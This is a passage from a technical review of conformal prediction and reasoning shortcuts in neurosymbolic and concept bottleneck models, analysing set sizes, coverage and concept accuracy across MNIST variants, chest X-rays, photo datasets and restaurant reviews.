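In *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*, Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024) consider programs that run on the output of a neural network, such as a query about the objects detected in a photo. Their method starts with the concepts, replacing each detected value with a prediction set. It then passes the sets through the program by *abstract interpretation*, a technique for running a program on many possible inputs at once. For example, if one digit is 2 or 3 and the other is 4, 5 or 6, their sum lies between 6 and 9.

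This approach aims to produce a final set that contains the true output with high probability, to let developers calibrate the parts of a program separately, and to handle structured values such as lists. Its weakness is that abstract interpretation can lose precision. For example, subtracting a number from itself always gives 0, but an analysis that knows only that the number is 2 or 3, and treats its two occurrences separately, gives −1, 0 or 1. When the whole program is known in advance, Ramalingam and colleagues therefore also apply conformal prediction at intermediate points. On programs that take MNIST digits or everyday photos from MS-COCO as input, they report sets of reasonable size that meet the coverage guarantee.

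Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction to search for a program instead of running a given one. Their tool, SmartLabel, asks the user questions until all the remaining candidate programs behave alike. It found the intended program in 98 percent of their benchmark tasks, with fewer than five rounds of questions on average. Earlier techniques found it in at most 65 percent.

When a model has learned a shortcut, deducing labels from its concept sets can make the label sets useless even if its label predictions are reliable. For example, a model trained on MNIST-Half may get 99 percent of the sums right while misreading every 2, 3 and 4. Its concept sets then contain all 25 pairs of digits, so the deduced label set contains every possible sum from 0 to 8. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, the fullest version of Ramalingam and colleagues' method avoids this by calibrating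 a separate label set and keeping only the labels that are also in the deduced set. However, it leaves the concept set unchanged.

Besides coverage for both sets, Bortolotti and colleagues require *consistency*, their name for agreement between concepts and labels under the rules, and *conciseness*, or small sets. They named their method COCOCO after conformality, consistency and conciseness. It first builds a label set L with allowance α and a concept set C with allowance β. It then revises both:

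L′ = L ∩ (labels that some combination in C implies)

C′ = C ∩ (combinations that imply some label in L).

The first line is deduction and the second is abduction. For images of a 2 and a 3 from MNIST-Half, suppose L is {5, 8} and C contains the nine pairs whose first digit is 2, 3 or 4 and whose second digit is 1, 2 or 3. These pairs have sums from 3 to 7, so deduction removes 8 from L. Abduction keeps the pairs in C that add up to 5 or 8, which are (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1).

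One revision step is always enough. It keeps a combination in C only if that combination implies a label in L, and it keeps that label too, because a combination in C implies it. Likewise, every label it keeps is implied by a combination it keeps. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the result is the largest consistent pair of subsets, so the revision never removes more than consistency requires.

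Two models are both certain that the digits in two images, a 2 and a 3, sum to 5. The first confidently follows a shortcut, and the second gives equal probability to the three label-perfect readings. The methods give sets of the following sizes.

| Method | Confident shortcut: sums | Confident shortcut: digit pairs | Shortcut-aware: sums | Shortcut-aware: digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label set only, with the most probable pair | 1 | 1, wrong | 1 | 1, possibly wrong |
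| Labels deduced from the concept set | 9 | 25 | 5 | 9 |
| Separate label set, concept set unrevised | 1 | 25 | 1 | 9 |
| COCOCO | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The revision has a cost in coverage. COCOCO loses the true concepts if the concept set misses them, which happens with probability at most β, or if the label set misses the true label, which happens with probability at most α. Both revised sets therefore have a coverage of at least

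1 − α − β,

or 80 percent if both allowances are 0.1. Actual coverage is higher if the two kinds of error tend to occur on the same inputs.

This bound requires *sound* rules, meaning that the true concepts always imply the true label. Shortcuts do not violate this condition, since they are faults of the extractor and not the rules, but incomplete rules do. In one of the paper's datasets, dogs and horses have the same concept description, as do cars and trucks, so the true concepts lead to the true label only about 80 percent of the time. The bound for the labels then falls to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62.

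### What the two set sizes measure

With the confident shortcut, COCOCO reduces 25 pairs to four, which are all the pairs of digits from 0 to 4 that add up to 5. Anyone who knew the sum could list these pairs without the images, so the extractor has contributed nothing to the final concept set. An accurate extractor would have given a set with only the correct pair, and the revision would have left that set unchanged.

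The size of the concept set before the revision therefore reflects the model's errors. The set is large when the model often gives the true concepts very little probability. Shortcuts can cause this, but so can blurred images and unreliable annotations. The size of the set abduced from the labels depends on how ambiguous the rules are and how many labels the label set contains. The model's concept predictions affect this size only through the label set.

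The size of the abduced set can be a misleading sign of shortcuts. In MNIST-Add, which has no shortcuts if the network reads each digit separately, an average of 6.7 digit pairs share the correct sum. In MNIST-Half, which has shortcuts, the average is only 2.5 if the four training sums are equally common.

The abduced set can also include concept pairs that the training data rule out. For images of a 2 and a 3 in MNIST-Half, it includes (1, 4). But to get the training sum 2 + 4 = 6 right, a network that read the 2 as 1 would have to read the 4 as 5, which is not among the digits 0 to 4. The shortcut-aware model therefore excludes (1, 4), leaving three pairs instead of four.

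A user who sees only a revised set of four candidates cannot tell whether the extractor narrowed down a much longer list or contributed nothing, leaving the rules to exclude all the other candidates. In the MNIST-EvenOdd experiments with models trained on labels alone, the extractor contributed nothing. The product set contained all 100 pairs, and the revised set had the same average size as the abduced set. For the Logic Tensor Networks, that size was 8.05, close to the average of 8 pairs that the training sums allow. Reporting the set's size before and after revision would reveal this failure.

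### Choosing a size instead of a coverage

Standard conformal prediction fixes the coverage and lets the set sizes vary. In a clinic it may be more useful to limit the size, for example to five candidates. Developers cannot simply raise the allowed error rate until the sets are small enough, because the standard guarantee assumes that this rate does not depend on the calibration scores. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore use *e-values*, which let developers choose the rate after seeing the scores.

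An e-value is a non-negative random quantity whose expected value is at most 1. The version in COCOCO compares a candidate's score with the average of all the scores:

E(x, c) = (n + 1) · s(x, c) / (s₁ + … + sₙ + s(x, c)).

The e-value of the true value has an expectation of at most 1 because the new example is exchangeable with the others. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/β with probability at most β, so the set consists of all candidates with an e-value below 1/β. With β = 0.1, these are the candidates whose score is less than ten times the average.

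If the allowance is chosen afterwards, the guarantee holds only in expectation. Coverage before the revision is at least 1 minus the average chosen allowance, but there is no separate guarantee for each choice.

E-values also make the Bonferroni correction unnecessary. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so one can average over the concepts and compare the result with a single threshold. But averaging can dilute strong evidence against a candidate. If one of 21 concepts in a combination has an e-value of 100 and the others are near zero, the average is about 4.8, which is below the threshold of 10, so the combination stays in the set. Bortolotti and colleagues found that with fixed allowances the e-value version gave larger sets than standard COCOCO on six of their eight datasets.

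They tested size budgets on chest X-rays. The concepts are four findings (fracture, pneumothorax, airspace opacity, and nodule or mass), which can occur in 16 combinations. The label is a severity level from 0 to 4, which the researchers defined as the number of findings. They set budgets of two severity levels and five combinations, and chose the smallest allowances that met both. Averaged over 100 resamplings of the calibration data and ten training runs, the results were as follows:

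| | Budget | Average set size | Coverage | 1 − average allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity levels | 2 | 1.80 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Combinations of findings | 5 | 3.57 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The budgets apply to the average set size, so a doctor could still see more than five combinations for some patients. Under the paper's theorem, both allowances count against each revised set, so the guaranteed lower bound on coverage is 1 − 0.18 − 0.23 = 0.59, not the value in the last column. When the researchers imposed only the budget for findings, coverage was 0.86, although 1 minus the average allowance was 0.90.

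The X-ray models had concept supervision, so the experiment does not show how a budget would work for a shortcut learned from labels alone, but the formula gives an indication. Suppose a model confidently misreads a share m of the calibration examples, with a score of 13.8 each, and its other scores are near zero. The average score is then about 13.8 · m, so every value to which the model assigns almost no probability has an e-value of about 1/m. The set excludes these values only if β is at least m. If the model misreads half of the digits, small sets require a β of at least 0.5, which lowers the guaranteed coverage to 50 percent or less. With a size budget, a shortcut therefore shows up as low guaranteed coverage instead of large sets.

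## Set sizes and coverage measured on eight datasets

In theory, a model that follows a confident shortcut needs concept sets with nearly every possible value, while a model that reads concepts correctly needs only one value per set. Bortolotti and colleagues did not design the COCOCO experiments to test for shortcuts, but we can use them to check whether trained models behave this way, because the appendix lists the sets before revision and the accuracy of each model's single best guess.

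The experiments used DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, trained with ten random seeds per dataset. A fifth of each test set served for calibration and the rest for evaluation, with a target coverage of 90 percent for both labels and concepts. Label performance determined the training settings and stopping point, so the models trained only on labels did not benefit from concept annotations before calibration.

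Four of the eight datasets are the digit tasks, and a fifth is the set of chest X-rays with four possible findings. RIVAL-10 and CIFAR-10 contain photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Their concepts are seven yes-or-no attributes, such as wheels, wings and hair, which allow 128 combinations. CEBaB contains restaurant reviews with five concepts: the overall rating and the opinions on food, service, noise and ambiance. Each concept is positive, negative, neutral or unknown, which allows 1,024 combinations. The label is the most common value among the five concepts, or "conflict" if positive and negative tie for first place.

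### The digit tasks

The table shows results for models trained on labels alone. Pair accuracy is the share of test examples for which the model's top prediction has both digits right. Set size is the average number of digit pairs in the product set before revision. The table includes its standard deviation over the ten runs unless that is zero.

| Task | Possible pairs | DeepProbLog: pair accuracy | Label accuracy | Set size | Logic Tensor Networks: pair accuracy | Label accuracy | Set size |
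|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | 100 | 98% | 98% | 1.0 | 97% | 97% | 1.0 |
| MNIST-Half | 25 | 50% | 99% | 25.0 | 50% | 83% | 19.5 ± 1.7 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 100 | 13% | 72% | 100.0 | 0% | 94% | 100.0 |
| Sum parity | 100 | 3% | 99% | 46.8 ± 36.7 | 3% | 98% | 100.0 |

MNIST-Add, the only one of these four tasks without shortcuts, has smaller sets than the other three. The cleanest comparison is between MNIST-Add and sum parity with DeepProbLog, because only the label differs. Both tasks use the same kind and number of digit pairs, the same network and the same training settings. Label accuracy is almost identical, but the average set contains 1 pair on MNIST-Add and 47 on sum parity.

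The pair accuracy of 50 percent on MNIST-Half fits the earlier results, in which models misread only the digits 2, 3 and 4. DeepProbLog's result on MNIST-EvenOdd is harder to interpret because it gets only 72 percent of the sums right, so it has not fully learned the task. Logic Tensor Networks are a clearer case. They get 94 percent of the sums right but none of the pairs, and their sets contain all 100 pairs.

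Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the sets of 100 pairs on MNIST-EvenOdd to the miscalibration that shortcuts cause, but in their appendix they cite the same sets as an example of how the Bonferroni correction inflates sets when there are many concepts. The correction cannot be the main reason for their size, because MNIST-Add also has two concepts and uses the same correction, but its sets contain a single pair.

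The wide spread for sum parity probably comes from two kinds of runs. The paper does not list individual runs, but the average and the spread fit three runs whose sets contain all 100 pairs and seven whose sets contain about 24. A set has 25 pairs if it combines the five digits of the correct parity for each image. A network that reads even digits as even and odd digits as odd, whatever values it gives them, would be expected to produce such sets. A network that swaps even and odd gives the true digit almost no probability, so its sets have to include all 100 pairs.

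Two other figures fit this explanation. A network that keeps the parity gets roughly one pair in 25 right and a network that swaps it gets none, so accuracy over the ten runs should average 2.8 percent, close to the reported 3 percent. The sets should imply one label in seven runs and both labels in the other three, an average of 1.3, close to the reported 1.34. If so, most of the DeepProbLog runs produced useful sets, which show that the model can tell a digit's parity but not its value. Logic Tensor Networks had the same accuracy but returned all 100 pairs in every run, so set size also depends on how a method distributes its smallest probabilities.

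### Why coverage says little by itself

Judged by coverage, the DeepProbLog models with shortcuts look better. Their sets contain the true pair in 100 percent of cases on MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 90 percent on MNIST-Add. But a set of all possible pairs always contains the true one. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) therefore distinguishes between reliable and informative predictions, giving the example of a very reliable interval that is too wide to be useful. Because conformal prediction guarantees coverage for any model, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) measures performance by set size, where smaller is better unless the set is empty.

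Empty sets explain why coverage on MNIST-Add is lower than the accuracy of the single guess, 90 percent instead of 98. When a model is right more often than the target requires, the threshold becomes so strict that for some images no digit meets it. About one pair in ten then gets an empty set. (The reported average size of 1.00 apparently does not count these sets as zero, since the labels deduced from the same sets average only 0.91.)

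Coverage of 100 percent is higher than the method should normally give. MNIST-EvenOdd has 192 calibration pairs, and the threshold for each digit is the 184th lowest score. Without tied scores, the set for one digit would contain the true value in about 184 of 193 cases, or 95 percent, and coverage of the pair would lie between 91 and 95 percent. Even random scores, if none were tied, would give sets of about 91 pairs instead of 100. Many scores must therefore be tied, probably because the software rounds the smallest probabilities to a common minimum. A threshold that includes one of these digits then includes them all.

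Coverage can also fall below the guaranteed level. On MNIST-Half, the sets from Logic Tensor Networks contain the true pair in 87 percent of cases, although they include 19.5 of the 25 pairs on average. The guarantee applies to the average over many possible calibration sets. The calibration set here had 84 pairs, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* points out that a particular predictor's coverage can deviate considerably from this average when the calibration set is small.

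The average may hide lower coverage on the pairs that the model misreads. If all the misses fell on those pairs, which make up half of the total, their coverage would be only 74 percent. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) warns that sets with this pattern may be useless when a clinician most needs to know the uncertainty.

### With and without concept supervision

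On the other four datasets, Bortolotti and colleagues trained models with and without concept supervision. They report the supervised results in the main text because training on labels alone gives "substantially larger prediction sets" that are harder to read. They ran the digit tasks only without concept supervision, so MNIST-Add is the only control for those tasks.

In the table, "without" and "with" refer to concept supervision. Concept accuracy is again the share of examples for which the whole combination of concepts is right. All sets are from before revision.

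| Dataset (possible combinations) | Method | Concept accuracy, without / with | Label accuracy, without / with | Set size, without | Set size, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (16) | DeepProbLog | 45% / 47% | 73% / 72% | 6.85 ± 2.53 | 5.30 ± 1.01 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 45% / 46% | 73% / 74% | 7.58 ± 2.49 | 6.58 ± 1.64 |
| RIVAL-10 (128) | DeepProbLog | 41% / 43% | 78% / 80% | 8.11 ± 2.22 | 6.33 ± 0.65 |
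| | Logic Tensor Networks | 14% / 41% | 56% / 72% | 12.00 ± 1.78 | 9.41 ± 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 (128) | DeepProbLog | 34% / 34% | 66% / 66% | 57.6 ± 25.0 | 20.8 ± 2.3 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 13% / 31% | 50% / 58% | 28.8 ± 3.7 | 19.7 ± 2.3 |
| Restaurant reviews (1,024) | DeepProbLog | 0% / 18% | 61% / 58% | 908 ± 76 | 75 ± 38 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 0% / 24% | 62% / 63% | 350 ± 34 | 36 ± 4 |

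Restaurant reviews show the largest difference. Without concept supervision, DeepProbLog's sets contain 89 percent of all combinations, and its best guess is almost never right. With supervision, the sets are twelve times smaller. A developer who compared only label accuracy would still choose the model without concept supervision, which scores 61 percent, compared with 58 percent for the supervised model.

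Set size is a weak signal for chest X-rays and RIVAL-10. With DeepProbLog, the difference in average set size between the two kinds of training is about 1.8 times its standard error on the X-rays and 2.4 times on RIVAL-10. With ten runs, the X-ray difference could easily be due to chance. A developer usually has only one model, and an average set of six combinations of findings could come from either kind of training.

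Concept supervision does not make the sets small, which suggests that some of their size comes from images that are hard to read. On the X-rays, a set of 5.3 combinations leaves more than two of the four findings undecided. Conformal prediction should produce larger sets when the image leaves the answer uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) notes that even sets built from the true probabilities should be larger for inputs whose outputs have higher entropy.

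Set size depends heavily on the images, as the two photo datasets show. They have the same classes, concepts and rules, so the rules allow the same confusions in both. Yet with concept supervision, DeepProbLog's sets are more than three times as large on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, as on RIVAL-10. The datasets also differ in the number of training images and in the network's starting weights, so resolution may not explain the whole gap. By comparison, leaving out the supervision on RIVAL-10 enlarges the sets by less than a third. A threshold on set size that flagged shortcuts on RIVAL-10 would therefore also flag every supervised model on CIFAR-10.

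The signal may also be weak because concept supervision barely improved DeepProbLog's concept accuracy on the X-rays and on RIVAL-10, so the comparison may not be between wrong concepts and right ones. On RIVAL-10, the supervised model reaches a label accuracy of 80 percent, about the highest its incomplete rules allow, but gets only 43 percent of the concept combinations right. Many of its concept errors therefore do not affect the label. The rule for "airplane", for instance, mentions only three of the seven attributes. If the supervised models also have poor concepts, similar set sizes are the correct result, and these two datasets can't show whether set size detects shortcuts in real images.

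Differences in training settings also complicate the comparison. DeepProbLog used the same settings with and without concept supervision on the X-rays, but not on the other three datasets. On CIFAR-10 even the optimisation algorithm differed, which could account for part of the gap between 57.6 and 20.8. Logic Tensor Networks used the same settings in both cases, and their gap on CIFAR-10 is smaller, 28.8 against 19.7. On restaurant reviews their set sizes differ by a factor of almost ten, which a change in settings cannot explain.

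Small calibration sets also add noise. The X-ray experiment has about 175 calibration images, and the Bonferroni correction allows each finding an error rate of 0.025. The threshold for a finding is therefore the fourth-highest of 175 scores, so a few unusual images can change the size of every set. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) describes this instability in conformal prediction generally and notes that it affects even well-trained models.

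### Reading accuracy, size and coverage together

On CIFAR-10, DeepProbLog's best guess is right 34 percent of the time with or without concept supervision, but its sets are almost three times as large without it. Accuracy counts every wrong guess equally, whereas set size depends on how much probability the model gives to the true combination when its guess is wrong. The supervised model's smaller sets suggest that its errors are less confident.

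Set size alone can make the worse concept predictor look better. Without concept supervision, Logic Tensor Networks are right only 13 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, far less often than DeepProbLog, but their sets are half as large.

Both numbers must be read alongside coverage, since a method can always make its sets smaller by missing the true value more often. On CIFAR-10 without supervision, coverage is 97 percent for DeepProbLog and 93 percent for Logic Tensor Networks, so DeepProbLog's sets are larger partly because they cover more than required. Accuracy of 98 percent with sets of one pair indicates sound concepts, while accuracy near zero with sets of nearly every candidate indicates confident errors. The X-ray models fall in between. Their top prediction is wrong more than half the time, but sets of 5 to 7 combinations contain the true one in 91 percent of cases, so the true combination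 usually ranks among the more probable candidates.

All these set sizes were also measured at a single target coverage. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) calls set size at a chosen error level a "snapshot" and recommends using the results at all levels. On MNIST-Half, the model misreads about half of the digits with near certainty, so the sets should stay large until the error allowance for each digit reaches about 50 percent and then shrink abruptly. The allowance at which they shrink would estimate the share of digits the model confidently misreads. With blurred images, the sets should instead shrink gradually as the allowance rises. Bortolotti and colleagues report fixed-level results only for 90 percent coverage, so their experiments cannot confirm these predictions.

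### How revision hides the warning

COCOCO removes every combination that contradicts the label set and outputs the revised set. The table compares DeepProbLog's concept sets before and after this step with the sets that follow from the label set and the rules alone.

| Dataset | Concept supervision | Before revision | After revision | Labels and rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | no | 1.00 | 0.99 | 6.01 |
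| MNIST-Half | no | 25.00 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | no | 100.00 | 12.13 | 12.13 |
| Sum parity | no | 46.81 | 27.92 | 45.19 |
| Chest X-rays | no | 6.85 | 3.36 | 5.05 |
| Chest X-rays | yes | 5.30 | 2.90 | 4.96 |
| Restaurant reviews | no | 907.88 | 670.15 | 742.55 |
| Restaurant reviews | yes | 75.06 | 53.49 | 504.38 |

After revision, the sets for MNIST-Half contain 2.2 pairs on average, fewer than for any of the four real datasets, even with concept supervision. A user who saw only these sets would think the model was one of the best in the study, although its best guess is wrong for half of the pairs. Coverage also looks normal, at 89 percent. It equals the label set's coverage because the revised set contains the true digits exactly when the label set contains the true sum.

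A user would normally see more candidates than the average of 2.2, because that figure includes empty sets. The label set is empty in about 11 percent of cases, and the concept set is then empty too. In the remaining cases, the concept set contains about 2.5 pairs, the average number that the training sums allow.

Bortolotti and colleagues present the reduction on MNIST-EvenOdd from 100 to 12.13 pairs as an 8.2-fold improvement, which it is for a user who needs a short list. Labels and rules alone give the same 12.13, which they do not comment on. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) gives theoretical support for using a drop in set size to measure how much new information contributes, up to errors in the model and the calibration. Here the new information is the predicted sum, not the predicted digits.

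The paper's consistency score does not expose the problem either. It measures the share of combinations in the concept set that agree with the label set. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the score before revision is 0.12, which is 12.13 divided by 100. After revision, it is 1.00 on every dataset by construction. DeepProbLog's single guesses also score 1.00 on all the digit tasks, including those where nearly all the guesses are wrong.

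Concept sets can remain large enough after revision to signal uncertainty. For the X-rays, the label sets from Logic Tensor Networks contained all five severity levels, so the rules could exclude almost no concept combinations. Without concept supervision, the concept sets shrank only from 7.58 to 7.54 combinations.

The last two columns of the table better indicate what the concept predictions contribute. On MNIST-Add, the revised set is 16 percent as large as the set from labels and rules alone, so the network excludes most of the pairs that the sum allows. On MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd, the figure is 100 percent. For restaurant reviews, it is 90 percent without concept supervision and 11 percent with it, which again clearly separates the two kinds of training. For chest X-rays, it is 67 percent without supervision and 58 percent with it, so this comparison does not separate them there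 either. The photo datasets don't allow the comparison, because their reported sizes for labels and rules alone are not usable. On CIFAR-10, that size is 172, more than the 128 combinations that exist, probably because the count includes a combination once for every label it fits.

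## Evidence from models that learn their own rules

COCOCO can remove wrong combinations of concepts only if someone has written down the rules, and in many applications nobody has. A *concept bottleneck model* learns its inference layer from data, along with the concept extractor. This layer is usually linear, with a weight for each pair of concept and label, so users can see which concepts a decision depended on. Developers normally train these models with concept annotations. Without them, a model can learn wrong concepts, wrong rules or both.

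Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (NeurIPS 2025), call this a *joint reasoning shortcut*. In their example, a model learns whether the sum of two digits is odd, but no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but for the missing kind of pair it gives −1, which isn't a valid label.

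### Counting joint shortcuts

A model that labels 0 as 2 and 2 as 0 has learned a shortcut if its rules are fixed, but if it learns the rules too, the swap is harmless as long as the inference layer uses the new names consistently. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore count a solution as correct if each learned concept matches one true concept up to renaming and the learned rules undo the renaming.

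Even so, learned rules admit more shortcuts than fixed ones. In sum parity with the digits 0 to 3, all pairs in the training set and one network for both digits, 32 maps produce the correct label for every pair under the fixed rule, and 31 of them are shortcuts.

If the model also learns a truth table for the 16 possible pairs, the only restriction on the network is that it must not give an even and an odd digit the same value. The solutions then depend on how many values it uses:

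| Values the network uses | Ways to read the digits | Truth tables for each | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (renaming only) | 24 | 1 | 24, all correct |
| 3 | 48 | 2⁷ = 128 | 6,144 |
| 2 | 12 | 2¹² = 4,096 | 49,152 |

The total is 55,296 joint shortcuts. (The paper's counts for this task are about twice as high, 63 and 111,000, so its software probably counted each solution twice. The ratio is nearly the same.)

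Most of these shortcuts differ only in table entries for values that the network never outputs. Ignoring those entries leaves 60 joint shortcuts, about twice as many as with the fixed rule. This ratio grows with the number of digits and is 16 for eight digits, by the paper's counts.

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that if a task has no fully confident joint shortcut, every model with the highest possible likelihood has the correct concepts and rules, up to renaming. As in the theory for fixed rules, they assume that images determine concepts and concepts determine labels. They also assume that when the extractor splits its probability between two concept combinations with different labels, the inference layer is less confident in its answer than it is for the more confidently labeled combination alone. Without this condition, a model could reach the highest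 likelihood with uncertain concepts.

Probabilistic logic layers meet this condition exactly. A bottleneck trained on MNIST-Add met it for 95 percent of the combinations tested and missed it by at most 0.0014 for the rest.

### What trained models learned

The experiments compare DeepProbLog, which is given the rules, with models that learn them from labels alone. One is a concept bottleneck, and another learns a truth table with probabilistic logic. A third adds a version of BEARS to the truth table. The learned values have no names, so the researchers matched them to the true ones as well as possible before scoring the digits. The table gives average F1 scores over five runs. The rule score measures how well the inference layer performs when given the true digits.

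| Model | MNIST-Add: labels | Digits | Rules | Sum parity: labels | Digits | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rules given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Truth table | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Truth table with BEARS | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

MNIST-Add has no joint shortcuts, because a network that merged two digits could not distinguish some pairs with different sums. On that task, the bottleneck recovers both the digits and addition. On sum parity, the truth-table model used only two of the ten digit values on average, having learned only to tell odd digits from even ones.

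BEARS made the networks use more values, but the paper reports no concept ECE, so it's unclear whether the ensemble became suitably uncertain. The ensemble's first member learns the rules, which then stay fixed while the other members learn new concept extractors. Disagreement between members can therefore reveal concepts that are ambiguous under those rules, but not uncertainty about the rules themselves.

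That doubt matters even when the concepts are correct. In the example with the missing pairs, a bottleneck trained on labels alone scored 0.99 on familiar pairs and 0.01 on missing ones. Full digit annotations raised the score on missing pairs only to 0.40. Also training the inference layer directly on true digits and their labels raised it to 0.97. Marconato and colleagues note in their survey that concept supervision can produce accurate concepts without the correct rules. A low concept ECE would not reveal this failure, and neither can benchmarks with fixed rules, because their rules are correct from the start.

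### Swapping concept extractors

If two bottlenecks have learned the same concepts, the inference layer of one should work with the extractor of the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) used this as a test in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained five models from different random seeds, combined each extractor with the inference layers of the other four, and measured how much accuracy fell.

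On CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species with 112 annotated attributes, swapping made almost no difference. The models identified 70.7 percent of the species with their own inference layers and 70.2 percent with swapped ones. These models had full concept supervision. To weaken it, the researchers used synthetic images of coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes, and reduced the weight of the concept annotations in the training loss. The values are percentages:

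| Weight of annotations | Label accuracy, own inference layer | Label accuracy, swapped | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |

With weak supervision, the original models are almost perfect, but swapped accuracy is close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. The concepts are even worse than the last column suggests, because a model that always answered "absent" would match 60 percent of the annotations. Each image has one of three shapes, one of three colours, one of two sizes and one of two positions, so four of the ten concepts are present.

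Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also trained one extractor with five inference layers at once, hiding a random fifth of the concepts from each layer. At a weight of 0.1, this raised swapped accuracy from 26.1 to 48.6 percent. At a weight of 0.01, swapped accuracy rose only from 20.5 to 27.1 percent, a small gain given that individual pairings varied by more than 20 points.

The swap test can give misleading results. If all birds with a certain wing pattern appear against a blue background, every extractor might learn to detect the background instead of the wing pattern, and the swap would still succeed. Two models trained without annotations could also learn the right concepts under different names and fail the test. With fixed rules, the test would detect nothing because every model has the same inference layer.

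The study also estimated uncertainty from the disagreement between the five extractors, measured as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This measure excludes uncertainty that all five share. On one photo of a groove-billed ani, the extractors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species. Fixing "grey legs" at its average probability reduced the uncertainty about the species by 0.18.

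Across the test set, disagreement about concepts was closely related to disagreement about species, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Disagreement about species had a correlation of −0.46 with whether the answer was correct, so disagreement helps find wrong labels. Whether it also finds unreliable concepts could not be tested on CUB, because none of the 112 concepts was unreliable by the study's criteria. The study counted a concept as unreliable if its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on images with and without it) was below 0.6 or a statistical test could not distinguish it from chance.

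The weakly supervised models on the synthetic images had many unreliable concepts, but the paper reports no uncertainty for them. Their extractors probably disagree widely, since the concepts' meanings vary from seed to seed. But some of that disagreement could come from naming alone, and a developer with a single model would not see the disagreement.

### Uncertainty in annotated bottlenecks

In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) give each concept a range of probabilities instead of a single one. They trained five concept predictors on top of a shared language model. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities form an interval, called a *credal* prediction. A separate output estimates how much human annotators would disagree about the concept.

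On CEBaB, the restaurant reviews from the previous section, disagreement between the predictors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with label errors when the language model was RoBERTa. An ordinary ensemble of bottlenecks reached 0.19. The output for human disagreement had a correlation of 0.79 with how often annotators marked a concept as unknown. When that output was low, the model got 78.8 percent of the labels right if the predictors largely agreed and 56.6 percent if they did not.

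These results concern ordinary difficulty more than shortcuts, because annotations fix what each concept means. The paper gives ECE values between 0.04 and 0.08, but does not state in its results whether they are for labels or concepts. On CEBaB, replacing the five concepts that had the most disagreement with their true values reportedly improved accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 18.7 for the five most ambiguous. This difference is hard to interpret because the paper lists only four concepts for the dataset, so both strategies should have replaced all of them.

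Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can annotate concepts more cheaply than people can. A developer describes a concept in words, and the model scores how well each image fits. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared bottlenecks trained on these annotations with one trained on human annotations. They measured concept quality by the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it.

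On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, all the bottlenecks had label F1 scores of at least 0.95. The concept AUC was 0.75 with human annotations and between 0.32 and 0.51 with the vision-language models. A value below 0.5 is worse than chance, which is implausible for an average over 39 concepts, so the order of the models is safer evidence than the values. On the bird photos, one bottleneck reached 0.79 with annotations from Grounding DINO, a model that locates described objects in images, and the human-annotated bottleneck reached 0.91.

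These figures show poor concept predictions behind accurate labels, but they do not measure calibration. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. Many of these systems also use similarity scores, which are not probabilities, from CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that a high score is hard to link to a location in the image, particularly when the image only suggests the concept. For example, a street scene might score highly for "pedestrian" even if no pedestrian is visible.

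Conformal methods have also been applied to concept bottleneck models, but their guarantees do not necessarily cover the concepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) builds sets of labels from the distance between the predicted concepts and a typical example of each class, and its coverage guarantee applies to the labels. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses CLIP and concepts generated by GPT-3, and sets limits on the model's risk. It verifies these limits on the calibration images, which is weaker evidence than a test on new images.

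### Low calibration error and surface cues

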